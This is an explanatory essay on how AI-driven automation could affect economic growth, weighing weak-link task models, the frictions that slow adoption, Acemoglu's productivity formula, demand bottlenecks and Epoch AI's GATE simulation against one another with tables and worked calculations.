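| Yearly gap between machines and people | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Growth of income per person at the start | 2% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% by 2075 | 6.1% by 2030, 9.6% by 2040 |
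| Outcome | Income 13% above its old trend in 2060 | Infinite income before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people |

The second calibration starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2 percent, about twice the actual rate, so it does not describe the present economy. Its dates make more sense as years elapsed from the start. If machines in every industry began to improve as computers have, weak links would hold off explosive growth for roughly 40 years.

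Jones and Tonetti summarise the strength of the loop between automation and ideas in a single number, which they approximate as

$$\Phi \approx \frac{h + x/(1-\sigma)}{g}$$

Here *h* is the yearly improvement in people's own productivity, *x* is the automation rate and *g* is the growth of total output. When the share of human tasks shrinks towards zero without reaching it, growth explodes if Φ is above one and settles at Φ*n*/(1 − Φ) if Φ is below one, where *n* is population growth. Φ is 0.95 in the first calibration and about 2 in the second. With population growth of 1 percent, a Φ of 0.95 implies long-run growth of 19 percent a year, while 0.9 would imply 9 percent and 0.8 only 4 percent. Because the long-run rate is so sensitive to Φ, it deserves little weight. The slow approach to it, which leaves growth at 2.5 percent in 2075, is the more useful result.

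Jones developed the argument for a wider audience in the summer 2026 issue of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*. He describes one future in which AI greatly accelerates growth within 25 to 30 years and another in which it is one more ordinary technology, and he expects the outcome to fall between them. He writes that growth could exceed 5 percent a year if AI eventually takes over almost all the weak links, but that this could take decades. According to 冷眸's Chinese translation, *AI与我们的经济未来* (2026), Anthropic approached Jones about a job after he had finished the article, and he went on leave from Stanford at the end of June to work there.

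Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) concludes from the article that the effect on total growth will look modest for years. That fits the first calibration but not the second. Moll and Imas consider growth of 4 to 5 percent, a rate between those of the two calibrations, a reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years.

### The last few percent of tasks

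Results for the distant future depend most on the share of tasks that machines can never do. Jones and Tonetti run each calibration three times. In one run, 3 percent of tasks always need people. In another, the share that needs people keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. In the third, machines can do every task by some finite date.

In the first calibration, complete automation leads to explosive growth. With 3 percent of tasks left to people, growth eventually falls to 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which people are assumed to improve at their work. The economist William Baumol described the mechanism in the 1960s. As everything else becomes cheap, work that improves slowly absorbs a growing share of spending, until its rate of improvement determines how fast the whole economy grows. Growth in the intermediate run rises very slowly towards its long-run rate.

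For the next 75 years, however, the three paths are indistinguishable, with growth rising slightly in all of them. An economist living in this model in 2090 could not tell from even perfect output statistics whether growth was going to explode or fade.

The model's equations show why the paths take so long to separate. If some tasks always need people, the whole workforce eventually moves into them, and income per person approaches a ceiling that rises only as fast as people get better at those tasks. The table below gives the approximate ceiling, using σ of 0.3 and the shares for 2023, when machines did 81 percent of tasks and capital earned 42 percent of income.

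| Share of tasks that always need people | Ceiling on income per person, relative to today | Years to reach it at 2% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 times | 58 |
| 5% | 8.5 times | 108 |
| 3% | 18 times | 145 |
| 1% | 85 times | 224 |

With 3 percent, the ceiling is so high that the economy can grow for most of a century before getting close to it. Growth would start to slow before income reached the ceiling, and the ceiling would be lower if people who change jobs are worse at the new ones. Even so, society would be very rich in the slow-growth outcome. The table also shows that the difference between 1 percent and zero, which is infinite in the long run, barely affects how rich people are by 2100.

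Past data cannot show what share of tasks will always need people. Jones and Tonetti fit a curve for how hard each task is for machines, so that their model matches capital's share of income in 1950, 1975, 2000 and 2023. Over that period, machines' share of tasks rose from 33 to 81 percent. The curve for the remaining 19 percent is an extrapolation, and all three versions of its far end fit the same history. They chose the 3 percent figure to illustrate a possibility, not as an estimate, and say that the fit to past data does not settle what happens in the long run.

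Examples of tasks that are hard to automate do not show that some work will always need people. Jones and Tonetti mention caring for a dementia patient through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and playing professional sports, but they expect people to do these for at least several decades, not necessarily forever. Sport could also need people forever without being a weak link, because it is probably what Restrepo calls supplementary work, whereas the model treats every task as a bottleneck.

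Jones and Tonetti keep the list of tasks fixed and treat an invention as a new way to do an old task. A satellite-guided tractor, for example, is a new way to till the soil. If people also invent essential tasks that only people can do, the human share could stop shrinking or even rise. Jones and Tonetti explored a version with new goods and report that many of its predictions were the same.

How much the last few percent of tasks matter depends on the forecast date. Under the first calibration, a forecaster can predict income in 2060 without taking a position on those tasks, but the growth record gives no basis for choosing between explosion and stagnation in 2200, so each outcome needs its own forecast. Under the second calibration, the same question matters within a few decades because the economy reaches the last tasks much sooner.

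### Would research go where the bottlenecks are?

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) accepts the model as a way to measure past automation but doubts that it will persuade anyone who expects rapid growth. The model assumes that a single stock of ideas makes machines better at all tasks in fixed proportions, but companies would in practice aim their research at the bottlenecks, because that is where the profits are.

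Jones and Tonetti's own data offer a test of whether larger rewards speed up automation. Between 1950 and 2023, the share of tasks done by people fell from 67 to 19 percent, but their share of income fell only from 65 to 58 percent. The average human task thus accounted for about three times as large a share of income as before, and the reward for automating it grew accordingly. Yet the automation rate stayed near 2 percent a year and slowed slightly after 2000. Perhaps the remaining tasks were harder to automate, which roughly offset the larger rewards.

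This weakens the objection as a general claim about incentives. The objection may still be right about AI, if AI makes it easier for companies to turn research money into automation. There is some evidence for this in the software industry, where the measured automation rate rose substantially over the period. Directed research would also do little in the run where 3 percent of tasks always need people, unless companies found ways to do without those tasks or to make people much better at them.

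Coey suggests that people and AI will often do a bottleneck task together, so better AI will make people more productive at it. In Jones and Tonetti's model, either machines or people do the whole task, and people improve by only 0.5 percent a year. Jones and Tonetti chose that figure by introspection, guided by the low historical value of *b*. But *b* could be as high as 1.1 percent if the automation rate is half of what they measured. If AI helped people improve by 2 percent a year at the remaining tasks, growth in the permanent weak-link case would settle at about 2 percent, close to its historical rate.

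### Digital workers and general-purpose robots

Coey also proposes adding digital workers to the model as a separate input that companies can accumulate. This alone would do little to remove the drag from slow-growing human labour, because machines in the model are already perfect substitutes for people within each task, and companies can already buy more of them. A digital worker is a machine that is good at many tasks, and its effect depends on how many. One that can do everything turns the model into the case of complete automation, while one that can do only office work leaves the physical weak links in place.

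The model is more vulnerable on a related assumption, that the relative difficulty of tasks stays fixed, so machines take over tasks one after another. A general-purpose AI might instead become capable of many remaining tasks at about the same time. This is the centre of Bayesian Investor's critique, which argues that AI crossed a threshold about a decade ago, when systems began to transfer what they learn from one task to another. It adds that data ending between 2017 and 2023 could hardly show the effect. Bayesian Investor expects robots with general human ability by about 2030 and growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, whereas the fastest scenario in the version of the model it discusses reaches 13 percent by then.

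For machines to go from 81 to 99 percent of tasks in five years, the rate would have to be about 59 percent a year, some 35 times the measured historical rate of 1.7 percent. The same change would take about 173 years at the historical rate and 70 years at the computer industry's 4.2 percent. Bayesian Investor bases its expectation mainly on METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete, which cover mostly software, and assumes that the trend extends to physical work. The measurements are good evidence of a break with the past in cognitive work. Extending the inference to physical tasks such as wiring a house or lifting a patient depends on robots, and a forecaster would want similar measurements of what robots can do.

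Bayesian Investor also claims that the elasticity stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human, which is only partly right. It expects the next weak links to be things like energy, and when the elasticity is low, a shortage of energy limits growth as much as a shortage of workers. But companies can build more power plants, so an energy shortage would probably ease faster than a labor shortage.

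### Old parameters in a new economy

Lucas's warning that parameters can shift with the regime applies to this model too, and the elasticity between tasks, σ, may be one of the parameters that shift. Companies that face a costly bottleneck for long enough may redesign their products to rely less on the bottleneck task, which would raise σ. In the approximation above, if the other inputs stay the same, raising σ to 0.5 increases Φ to about 1.3, which is enough for an eventual explosion, while lowering σ to 0.2 reduces Φ to about 0.9.

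But the inputs are linked. Given the measured automation rate, a σ of 0.5 would imply that *b*, the contribution of people and other sources to TFP growth, has averaged −0.9 percent a year or lower since 1950. Nothing obvious would explain such a decline. Someone who prefers 0.5 for the past should therefore probably also accept a lower automation rate, which would bring Φ below one again. A future rise in σ would not be subject to this constraint, but nobody has yet observed one.

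The equation for new ideas also includes parameters based on past data. Jones and Tonetti set φ, the exponent on existing ideas, at −2, so each advance makes the next much harder. Coey thinks AI may raise φ by helping scientists find and combine earlier work. In the first calibration, raising φ from −2 to −1 would increase Φ from 0.95 to about 1.4, and raising it only to −1.8 would be enough to push Φ above one.

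A small change in one parameter can thus turn steady growth into an eventual explosion, but the date hardly comes closer. Jones and Tonetti give a rough formula for the time until income becomes infinite:

$$t = \frac{1}{(\Phi-1)\,g_0}$$

where *g*₀ is initial growth in income per person. With Φ at 1.43 and initial growth of 2 percent, the answer is about 116 years. The formula probably errs on the early side, since it gives 23 years for the second calibration and their full simulation takes about 40.

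Coey's last objection concerns AI that improves itself. In the model, better AI speeds up research only by raising total output, which funds more research of every kind. Davidson and colleagues model software research as a separate feedback loop, and in their simulation growth explodes despite bottlenecks if machines take over other tasks fast enough. The two models differ less in the effect of weak links than in how quickly those links disappear. The best evidence on that speed is a record of which tasks machines have recently learned to do at a competitive cost, but the data behind the first calibration end in 2023.

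## How much weight to give today's frictions

A machine that can do a task at a competitive cost raises output only once someone uses it. Firms have to buy it, rearrange jobs around it and often get permission to use it, and customers have to want what it makes. Anything that slows or limits this process is a friction. Economists who expect modest effects from AI emphasize how strong frictions are today, while those who think explosive growth is plausible expect many of them to weaken or disappear. Who is right about a particular friction depends on whether it delays AI's effect or permanently limits it, and on whether anyone gains enough from removing it.

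### Delays and caps

Some frictions only delay an outcome, while others limit its size however long people wait. If a hospital takes ten years to adopt a system that could read its scans today, patients benefit ten years late. But if there is only enough of some irreplaceable metal to build a thousand such systems, most hospitals never get one.

Latham-Proença (2026), in *Catch-up growth after AI*, models a lag that delays growth but does not cap it. Growth speeds up as automation gets cheaper, but economies behind the technological frontier follow the leaders with a fixed lag. This can still matter a great deal, because a 20-year lag makes the leaders 1.5 times as rich as the followers when growth is 2 percent a year, and 6.7 times as rich when growth is 10 percent.

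A delay can also lower the growth rate itself if it recurs in every round of reinvestment. Suppose machines build machines, and the capital stock would grow by 35 percent a year if each new machine were ready within a year. If every machine takes three years longer to build, growth settles at about 20 percent, because the output that pays for the next machines also arrives later. Erdil and Besiroglu found that long construction times do not rule out explosive growth in general, but in this example they keep growth below the 30 percent threshold.

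### Who gains from removing a friction?

Frictions often weaken as AI improves, because people have more to gain from removing them. If a power plant will earn $1 million a day, finishing it 100 days early is worth $100 million, so the owner can afford to pay crews to work through the night. But concrete still takes time to harden, so no reward, however large, can reduce construction time to zero.

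A large reward for removing a friction has little effect if the people who would receive it lack the power to do so. Suppose the law requires a lawyer to draft every contract for $1,000, and AI could do it for $100. Clients would gain $900 per contract if the law changed, but lawyers would lose most of their income from contracts and would lobby against the change. As AI improves, both groups have more at stake, so we cannot predict from economics alone whether the law will survive. By contrast, a firm that loses money by delaying AI adoption can end the delay itself.

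| Friction | Delay or cap? | What happens as the reward grows |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption lags | Delay | They shrink, because waiting costs firms more |
| Reorganising firms | Delay | It speeds up, partly because new firms replace old ones |
| Licensing rules | Delay if governments repeal them, otherwise a cap on the work they cover | Unclear, because the pressure to keep them also grows |
| Construction times | Delay, and slower growth if every round of reinvestment has to wait | They shrink to a physical minimum |
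| Retraining | Delay | It speeds up somewhat, but learning takes time |
| Preference for human service | Cap on the services concerned | It persists, and may strengthen as people get richer |
| Scarce materials | Delay if people can find substitutes or new deposits, otherwise a cap | High prices encourage mining, recycling and redesign |

These are judgements about typical cases. Retraining, for example, is a delay for the economy, but for a 60-year-old worker it can last the rest of a career. The scenarios that Korinek and colleagues prepared for Anthropic include this friction, since workers displaced by AI must search for jobs in other occupations.

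### Acemoglu's formula

Acemoglu's forecast shows what follows if present conditions are a good guide to the next ten years. His formula multiplies four numbers:

$$\text{TFP gain} = \text{exposed share} \times \text{profitable share} \times \text{cost saving} \times \text{labour share}$$

The exposed share is the part of GDP that comes from tasks AI could affect. The profitable share is the fraction of those tasks that firms would save money by automating. The cost saving is the average reduction in labour costs on the tasks they do automate. The last term, labour's share of the cost of a task, converts this into a saving on total cost. Acemoglu's values are 20, 23, 27 and 53.5 percent, which multiply to 0.66 percent. He took the 23 percent from a study of computer vision and the 27 percent from early experiments with language models at work.

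Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula in 2024 with higher values and got 6.8 percent over ten years, or about 0.7 percentage points a year. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* lists both sets of inputs. The last column of this table shows Acemoglu's result recalculated with one of Aghion and Bunel's values at a time.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Acemoglu's ten-year gain with only this input changed |
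|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed share of GDP | 20% | 60% | 2.0% |
| Share of exposed tasks profitable to automate | 23% | 50% | 1.4% |
| Saving in labour costs | 27% | 40% | 1.0% |
| Labour share | 53.5% | 57% | 0.7% |
| All four | 0.66% in total | 6.8% in total | 6.8% |

The tenfold difference comes from multiplying moderately higher values for three inputs. Tripling the exposed share matters most, but on its own it brings the gain to only 2 percent. A reader choosing between the two forecasts therefore has to check each value separately.

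According to 梁 (2026), in *谁想体验一把集体失业？*, the formula applies a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. Under this theorem, an advance matters to the economy in proportion to the share of the economy it affects. The theorem is an approximation for small changes, but even in the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, its result is fairly close to that of their full model. Multiplying the four inputs gives a TFP gain of 14.4 percent over six years, and the full model gives 13.4 percent.

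The formula's deliberate omissions matter more than this error. It has no term for new products, AI that speeds up research, or machines that build more machines. Acemoglu adds an estimate of extra investment separately, which is why his GDP forecast is higher than his TFP forecast. Even if AI could do all work, every task were profitable to automate and labour costs fell to zero, the formula with his labour share would give a total gain of 53.5 percent, or about 4.4 percent a year for ten years. It therefore cannot produce explosive growth, and a low result from it is not evidence against such growth later.

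Frictions enter mainly through the share of tasks that firms find profitable to automate, which depends on the price of AI. Suppose the yearly savings from automating different tasks are spread evenly between zero and $100,000, and installing and running AI costs $77,000 a year per task. Firms then profit from automating 23 percent of tasks. If the cost halves, they profit from automating 62 percent, and Acemoglu's total gain rises to about 1.8 percent with his other values unchanged. A measurement of the profitable share can therefore become outdated quickly, even if firms make decisions the same way as before. Acemoglu's exposed share can also rise as AI learns new tasks.

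### Slow diffusion and the productivity J-curve

Economists' best reason for expecting long delays is the history of earlier technologies. In 1987, Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. 梁 recounts that computers' contribution appeared there in the mid-1990s. Diane Coyle credits broadband with raising annual US growth by about a percentage point in the late 1990s, to roughly 5 percent (*Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’*, Bennett School of Public Policy, 2026). That effect was substantial but far too small to produce double-digit growth.

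One cause of delay is the slow replacement of old equipment. InvestorDaily's *Experts question impact of AI on productivity amid global growth concerns* quotes an economist named Slater on this point, who cites the historian Nicholas Crafts's finding that a general-purpose technology can have a small or even negative effect on growth at first. Yearly investment is only a small fraction of the capital stock. Suppose it is 8 percent of the stock and 5 percent of old capital wears out each year. Even if all investment went into AI-ready equipment, such equipment would make up a third of the stock after five years and 55 percent after ten. If investment doubled and output kept pace with capital, the share after ten years would be 79 percent. This friction therefore weakens when investing becomes more rewarding.

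Another cause is that firms have to reorganize, and statisticians record the cost of that before its benefits. Suppose 100 workers produce $10 million of goods a year. For three years, ten of them redesign procedures and train colleagues instead, so measured output falls to $9 million. If that work is worth $1 million a year to the firm, true output has not fallen, but the statistics show a 10 percent drop in productivity. In the fourth year, the new procedures raise output from $9 million to $12 million. Measured productivity rises by a third, although part of the increase is a return on the earlier, unrecorded investment. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson named this pattern the productivity J-curve, after the shape of the measured path.

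In *AI and growth*, a Kent Clark Center poll of economists, Syverson applied the idea to AI and expected early measured gains to understate true productivity growth. Acemoglu, in the same poll, stressed the time it takes to perfect applications and adopt them in complex organisations. His comment is compatible with Syverson's but doesn't imply that productivity is mismeasured.

The J-curve can hide a modest gain in output for years, but it can hide a very large one only briefly. If true output grew by 10 percent a year and measured output by 2 percent, unrecorded investment would have to reach 7 percent of true output after one year, 14 percent after two and 20 percent after three. Firms would soon have to devote so much effort to reorganisation that surveys of working hours would show it.

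Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that AI adoption is growing rapidly, but that most firms use AI little or not at all. They find only small effects on productivity so far, and think its recent pickup probably has causes that predate generative AI. These results are as consistent with large gains after a slow start as with lasting disappointment. Some economists surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute gave another reason for a slow start: capital is moving into computing and data centres before productivity improves.

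### Five assumptions for double-digit growth

Moll and Imas argue for a delay even though they are, in their words, "extremely bullish on AI". They accept that AI's abilities are exploding, and they show that a textbook growth model with innocent-looking values can turn this into double-digit growth. For such growth to come within the next 10 to 15 years, however, they think that all five of these assumptions must hold:

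1. Automation is fast and spreads through the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on the things machines make.
3. Someone buys the output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. No AI-driven cyber incidents destroy economic value.
5. AI automates research, so technology improves explosively.

They stress that their baseline of 4 to 5 percent is enormously uncertain and is not a forecast. Moll has also bet $40,000 that the US will not have explosive growth through 2033, under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026).

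Today's evidence best supports skeptics of rapid growth on the need for fast automation, since most firms have barely begun to use AI. Some economists in the Forecasting Research Institute survey also pointed out that no developed economy has sustained double-digit growth. But as Besiroglu noted in the debate with Clancy, economies catching up with richer ones have grown that fast many times. They built factories and moved farm workers into new jobs as they grew, so construction and retraining cannot by themselves hold growth below 10 percent. Catching up is easier in one respect, because firms can copy methods that already work elsewhere, while firms at the frontier have to discover how to use AI.

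Continued spending on automated goods matters because real GDP growth is roughly the average growth of its parts, weighted by spending on each. Suppose output of automated goods grows by 15 percent a year and everything else by 1 percent. If automated goods take 70 percent of spending, the economy grows by 10.8 percent. If their share falls to 30 percent because they have become so cheap, it grows by only 5.2 percent, even though the machines improve as fast as before. This weak-link mechanism can slow growth well before machines reach their limits.

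Moll and Imas name three things that could keep people spending on work that machines have not fully automated: messy jobs, relational goods and scarce physical inputs. Messy jobs concern how firms organise production. Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job* distinguishes tasks from jobs and questions whether jobs would disappear even if AI fully automated most of their tasks within 12 to 18 months. If jobs would survive, the cost of reorganising a firm depends on how closely its tasks are linked, and a count of automatable tasks does not measure this.

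The value of relational goods, such as live performances, depends partly on the person who provides them. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas expects spending to move towards these goods as others become plentiful, much as 40 percent of American workers once moved off farms into factories and offices. In a conversation with Imas, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel questioned whether people serving other people could make up a large part of the economy. They disagree about future tastes, and the history of farming cannot settle that. People ate only slightly more as food got cheaper, but nobody knows how many services from other people a much richer population would want.

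A single cyber incident, by contrast, would have little effect on average growth. If an attack permanently destroyed 5 percent of output, growth in that year would fall from 10 to 4.5 percent, but average growth over 15 years would fall by only about 0.4 percentage points. Cyberattacks would rule out double-digit growth only if they recurred or if fear of them stopped firms from using AI widely.

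Explosive growth does not strictly require the assumption about research. Erdil and Besiroglu's model produces growth above 30 percent with no improvement in technology, as long as digital workers are cheap and people save enough. But this defence is weaker for explosive growth within 10 to 15 years, because machines cannot yet do all work, and making them able to do it in that time would probably take very fast research.

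If each of the five assumptions had a 60 percent chance of holding and they were independent, the chance of all five holding would be about 8 percent. But they are linked, since AI that transforms research could also make robots cheaper and systems more secure. If they always held or failed together, the chance would be 60 percent. Readers can therefore infer little from the number of assumptions without an estimate of how they are linked, which Moll and Imas do not give.

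### Would anyone buy the output?

The demand assumption has received the least attention in growth models. Coyle observes that almost all economic studies of AI concern its potential to raise productivity, and that few address what the higher productivity is for. Extra human workers spend the wages they earn, but the earnings of AI systems go to their owners, who may not want to consume as much.

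A working paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, examines how weak consumer demand could slow automation (Rungcharoenkitkul, *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks*, October 2026). As machines take over more work, investment takes up a larger share of output and consumption a smaller one. The returns on new AI depend on selling to consumers, so the shrinking consumer market reduces the reward for further innovation. In the last step, described in the BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026*, firms that look ahead see too few future customers and decide not to automate the next task, so productivity stalls even though the technology could go further. The report simulates this outcome alongside three others (business as usual, a bounded boost to productivity, and transformative growth), using a model with two types of household that spend different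 fractions of extra income.

As a rough calculation, suppose wage earners spend 90 percent of their income and owners of capital spend 50 percent. If labour's share of income falls from 60 to 45 percent, consumption falls from 74 to 68 percent of output. Consumer spending then drops only if output rises by less than about 9 percent. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, which has the same fall in labour's share, US output is 32 percent higher than it would be without AI, so consumer spending would still be 21 percent higher. In this case, weak demand would slow the boom but not stop it.

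This concern is nearly the reverse of Seth Benzell's, which is that automation would leave too little saving to fund investment. The two problems cannot hold back the same economy at the same time, and which is more likely depends on who owns the machines and how those owners spend.

In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas worked through models of weak demand and concluded that output would shrink only under unrealistic assumptions. Under milder ones, job losses could still push AI-driven growth towards the low end of current forecasts, but governments could counteract this, for example by using taxes and payments to households to move income to people who would spend it. Policy could therefore remove the limit that weak demand puts on growth. No firm could profitably do this alone, because if it raised wages, its workers would spend most of the extra money on other firms'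 products.

### Ten years and eighty years

A friction that determines a ten-year forecast can barely affect an eighty-year one. The table compares three economies that would all grow by 10 percent a year without frictions. In the second, a delay holds growth at 2 percent for the first 20 years. In the third, a shortage of some input limits output to 20 times its present level.

| | Output after 10 years | Output after 80 years |
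|---|---|---|
| No friction | 2.6 times | about 2,000 times |
| 20-year delay | 1.2 times | about 450 times |
| Cap at 20 times present output | 2.6 times | 20 times |

After ten years, the delay has removed most of the gain and the cap has had no effect. After eighty years, the delayed economy is growing as fast as the one without frictions, while growth in the capped economy has stopped. The delay doesn't affect whether double-digit growth occurs, but it still leaves people poorer than they would have been, by a factor of about 4.5.

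Someone forecasting 2036 should study adoption, permits and construction in detail, but for 2106 it is more useful to ask which frictions could last that long, such as a material without substitutes, a permanent legal ban or a lasting preference for work done by humans. Moll and Imas explicitly leave open what the economy might look like in 2080 or 2100, so their argument is compatible with explosive growth later this century. Citing their 4 to 5 percent as a long-run limit on growth would be a mistake.

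### Could AI speed up its own adoption?

Someone who expects fast growth can reply that past delays are a poor guide to AI, because AI can do some of the adoption work itself. It could write the software that connects old systems, document a firm's procedures and train the staff. An AI system that uses the same programs as an office worker might also require firms to reorganise less than computers did in 1987. Coey makes a similar point about growth models, whose parameters reflect the past 40 years and may change with AI.

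As in the earlier example of a drug project, the steps that AI cannot speed up limit the gain. Suppose a company needs five years to rebuild its software and procedures, then two to retrain staff and three to get permits and construct buildings. If AI does the first step ten times faster, the whole project takes five and a half years instead of ten.

New firms can avoid reorganisation by starting with AI, but they have to grow before they affect total output. A new firm with 1 percent of a market reaches half of it in about 11 years if its sales relative to its rivals' rise by 50 percent a year, and in under seven years if they double each year. In industries with long contracts or strict licensing, even a much better product may not win customers that fast.

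Present data cannot show how much AI speeds up its own adoption. Carollo and colleagues found that AI has spread rapidly, which supports the argument that it does. But most firms use it only lightly, which suggests that buying AI is much quicker than reorganising work around it. Moll and Imas suspect that some people expect very fast growth because they extrapolate from their immediate surroundings to the rest of the economy. A programmer who can adopt a new AI tool in an afternoon may therefore underestimate how long a hospital or a power company would need. The opposite error is to assume that AI will face the whole lag that computers did, including the time people spent writing software.

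## Adding frictions to a simulation: the GATE model

Frictions interact, so it is hard to judge their combined effect by considering them one at a time. In a simulation, an economist can switch on several at once and recompute the path of growth. Researchers at Epoch AI did this with GATE, the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, released in March 2025. Its default settings, with the optional frictions switched off, produce the forecast of 30 percent growth by 2035.

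### From investment to automation and back

The model is a loop. Investment buys computing power, which lets AI automate more tasks. This raises output, which pays for more investment.

Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues (2025), in *GATE*, begin by turning money into "effective compute", the number of operations that computers can perform in a year multiplied by the efficiency of their software. Research improves both chips and software. Better software makes every existing chip more useful, while a better chip design helps only when someone buys the new chips. Buying them in a hurry is expensive. If a year's new computing power equals a fraction *x* of the existing stock, the default settings multiply its normal price by

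$$\frac{(1+2x)^4-1}{8x}$$

Adding 10 percent to the stock raises the price by about a third. Adding as much as already exists raises it tenfold.

Effective compute then goes either to training AI systems, which determines what tasks they can do, or to running them, which determines how many digital workers are available. The largest training run at the start of 2025 used about 5 × 10²⁵ operations. The simulation starts with AI able to do 10 percent of tasks, and that share begins to rise once training reaches about 10^30.6 effective operations. From there, each tenfold increase adds about 15 percentage points, until AI can do all tasks at 10^36.5. Letting an AI system work longer on a problem can make up for a training run that is up to about 300 times too small.

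People and digital workers are perfect substitutes in any task that AI can do. All tasks together form a combined labour input *T*, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.61 between tasks, so those left to people hold back the rest. Output is then

$$Y = A\,T^{0.65}K^{0.35}$$

where *K* is ordinary capital and *A*, the level of technology, never changes. When AI can do every task, both *T* and *K* are accumulable, and the economy approaches the *Y* = *AK* case of full automation.

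The simulation replaces firms and markets with a single planner, who divides output between consumption and investment to maximise the lifetime well-being of an average household. The planner knows in advance how automation will unfold.

### Which inputs has anyone observed?

GATE combines ordinary economic estimates with engineering trends and guesses about AI that nobody has built.

| Input | Default value | Basis |
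|---|---|---|
| Output elasticity of capital | 0.35 | Estimates for existing economies |
| Elasticity of substitution between tasks | 0.61 | Published estimates from 0.45 to 0.87 |
| Share of tasks AI can do at the start | 10% | Inferred partly from spending on computing |
| Yearly gain in computing per dollar of chips | 27.5% at first | Extrapolated trend |
| Yearly gain in software efficiency | 70% at first | Extrapolated trend |
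| Training needed to automate every task | 10^36.5 operations | Never observed |
| Training at which automation starts to spread | About 10^30.6 operations | Never observed |
| Highest possible gain in software efficiency | 10,000-fold | Never observed |
| Computing needed to match a person at the hardest task | 10²⁴ operations a year | Never observed |

According to Epoch AI's documentation for the model, the results depend most on the two training thresholds and on the returns to hardware and software research. Both thresholds lie far from present data. The threshold for full automation is based on comparisons with the human brain and with evolution, and users can set it anywhere from 10³³ to 10⁴¹ operations, a 100-million-fold range. To set the limit on software, Erdil and colleagues considered three rough arguments, which gave maximum gains of about 10 thousand, 10 billion and a trillion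 times, and chose the lowest.

The last row of the table gives a more cautious estimate than Erdil and Besiroglu's earlier paper. At the model's initial chip price, a digital worker for the hardest task needs about $1 million of hardware, compared with $15,000 in that paper. However, better software and chips reduce this cost during the simulation.

The elasticity of 0.61 has better support, but the estimates behind it are for capital and labour, so it may be too high for tasks. GATE's sliders also allow Jones and Tonetti's value of 0.3.

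### Growth before full automation

With the default settings, world output grows by more than 20 percent a year once AI can do about 30 percent of tasks, and by more than 30 percent a year once it can do 50 to 70 percent of tasks. Potlogea and Ho, who both worked on GATE, had expected full automation to produce explosive growth but were surprised that growth accelerated so much so long before then. In the default simulation, output also grows by 23 percent in 2027, which they called extremely unlikely.

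The production function partly explains how growth can be so fast while people still do most tasks. Suppose digital workers are plentiful in every task AI can do, while ordinary capital stays the same. If AI's share of tasks rises from 30 to 40 percent, the workers it displaces move to the remaining tasks and output rises by 29 percent. The yearly growth rate depends on how long the rise in AI's share takes.

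| | In 1 year | In 2 years | In 5 years | In 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default settings | 29% | 14% | 5.2% | 2.6% |
| Displaced workers cannot change tasks | 17% | 8.0% | 3.1% | 1.6% |
| Elasticity between tasks of 0.3 | 15% | 7.4% | 2.9% | 1.4% |

Extra capital would raise all these rates. Even so, the same level of automation can accompany a boom or fairly ordinary growth, depending on how fast AI is taking over further tasks. The result "20 percent growth at 30 percent automation" therefore reflects the speed of automation in this simulation as much as it reflects weak links.

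That speed comes partly from the lack of any delay in adoption. The automated share in GATE is the share of tasks that AI can do, and the planner can assign digital workers to those tasks as soon as there is computing power to run them.

### Three brakes

Potlogea and Ho looked for forces that might tame the model and tested three, all of which the default settings leave out.

- AI developers capture only part of the benefit of their research, because others copy or build on it. In the test, the planner acts as if only a tenth of research spending had any effect, and never learns otherwise.
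- Investors are unsure how far automation can go. The planner starts with a 50 percent chance that AI will never do more than 30 percent of tasks and a 50 percent chance that it will eventually do all of them.
- Workers cannot change jobs. When AI takes over a task, the people who did it do not move to another, so the remaining tasks get no extra labour.

With all three switched on, growth still reached 12 percent a year when AI could do 40 percent of tasks. That is about the peak rate of the East Asian economies in the 20th century. Growth became explosive around full automation.

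This result is good evidence that the acceleration in GATE does not depend on workers finding new jobs easily. The assumption that none of them ever do is harsher than reality, as Erdil and colleagues acknowledge. The result is weaker evidence about frictions in general, because two of the three frictions stop having an effect before the simulation ends. Once AI passes 30 percent of tasks, the planner knows that full automation is possible, so that uncertainty is already gone at 40 percent. Difficulty changing jobs stops mattering when no task needs a person. The uncertainty setting also doesn't test what happens if a more pessimistic path is the true one, since the true path in the simulation is always the most optimistic one that investors consider possible.

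In the terms of the previous section, Potlogea and Ho tested delays but no cap. The model has a setting for land and other inputs whose supply cannot grow, but they left it at its default of zero. Even when a user raises it, the elasticity of substitution between land and everything else is one, so land constrains growth less than in the earlier example, where it stopped growth at 20 times present output. A run with a low elasticity for land or energy would be a much more severe test of explosive growth than a run with immobile workers.

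Users can also limit the share of tasks that AI will ever do. According to Epoch AI's documentation, a limit of, say, 80 percent usually has little effect on the path until AI reaches that share. This fits Jones and Tonetti's finding that the last few percent of tasks matter little until machines get close to automating them.

### The missing trillions

In the default simulation, the best investment in AI for 2025 is $25 trillion, about 24 percent of world output. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent about $410 billion on capital investments that year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026), which is about a sixtieth of the model's figure. Their plans for 2026, listed in Fortune's October article *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree*, add up to as much as $740 billion. These totals include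 some spending unrelated to AI and leave out other companies, but no reasonable correction would close the gap. If the four companies' spending kept growing by 80 percent a year, roughly its pace from 2025 to 2026, it would reach $25 trillion in 2032.

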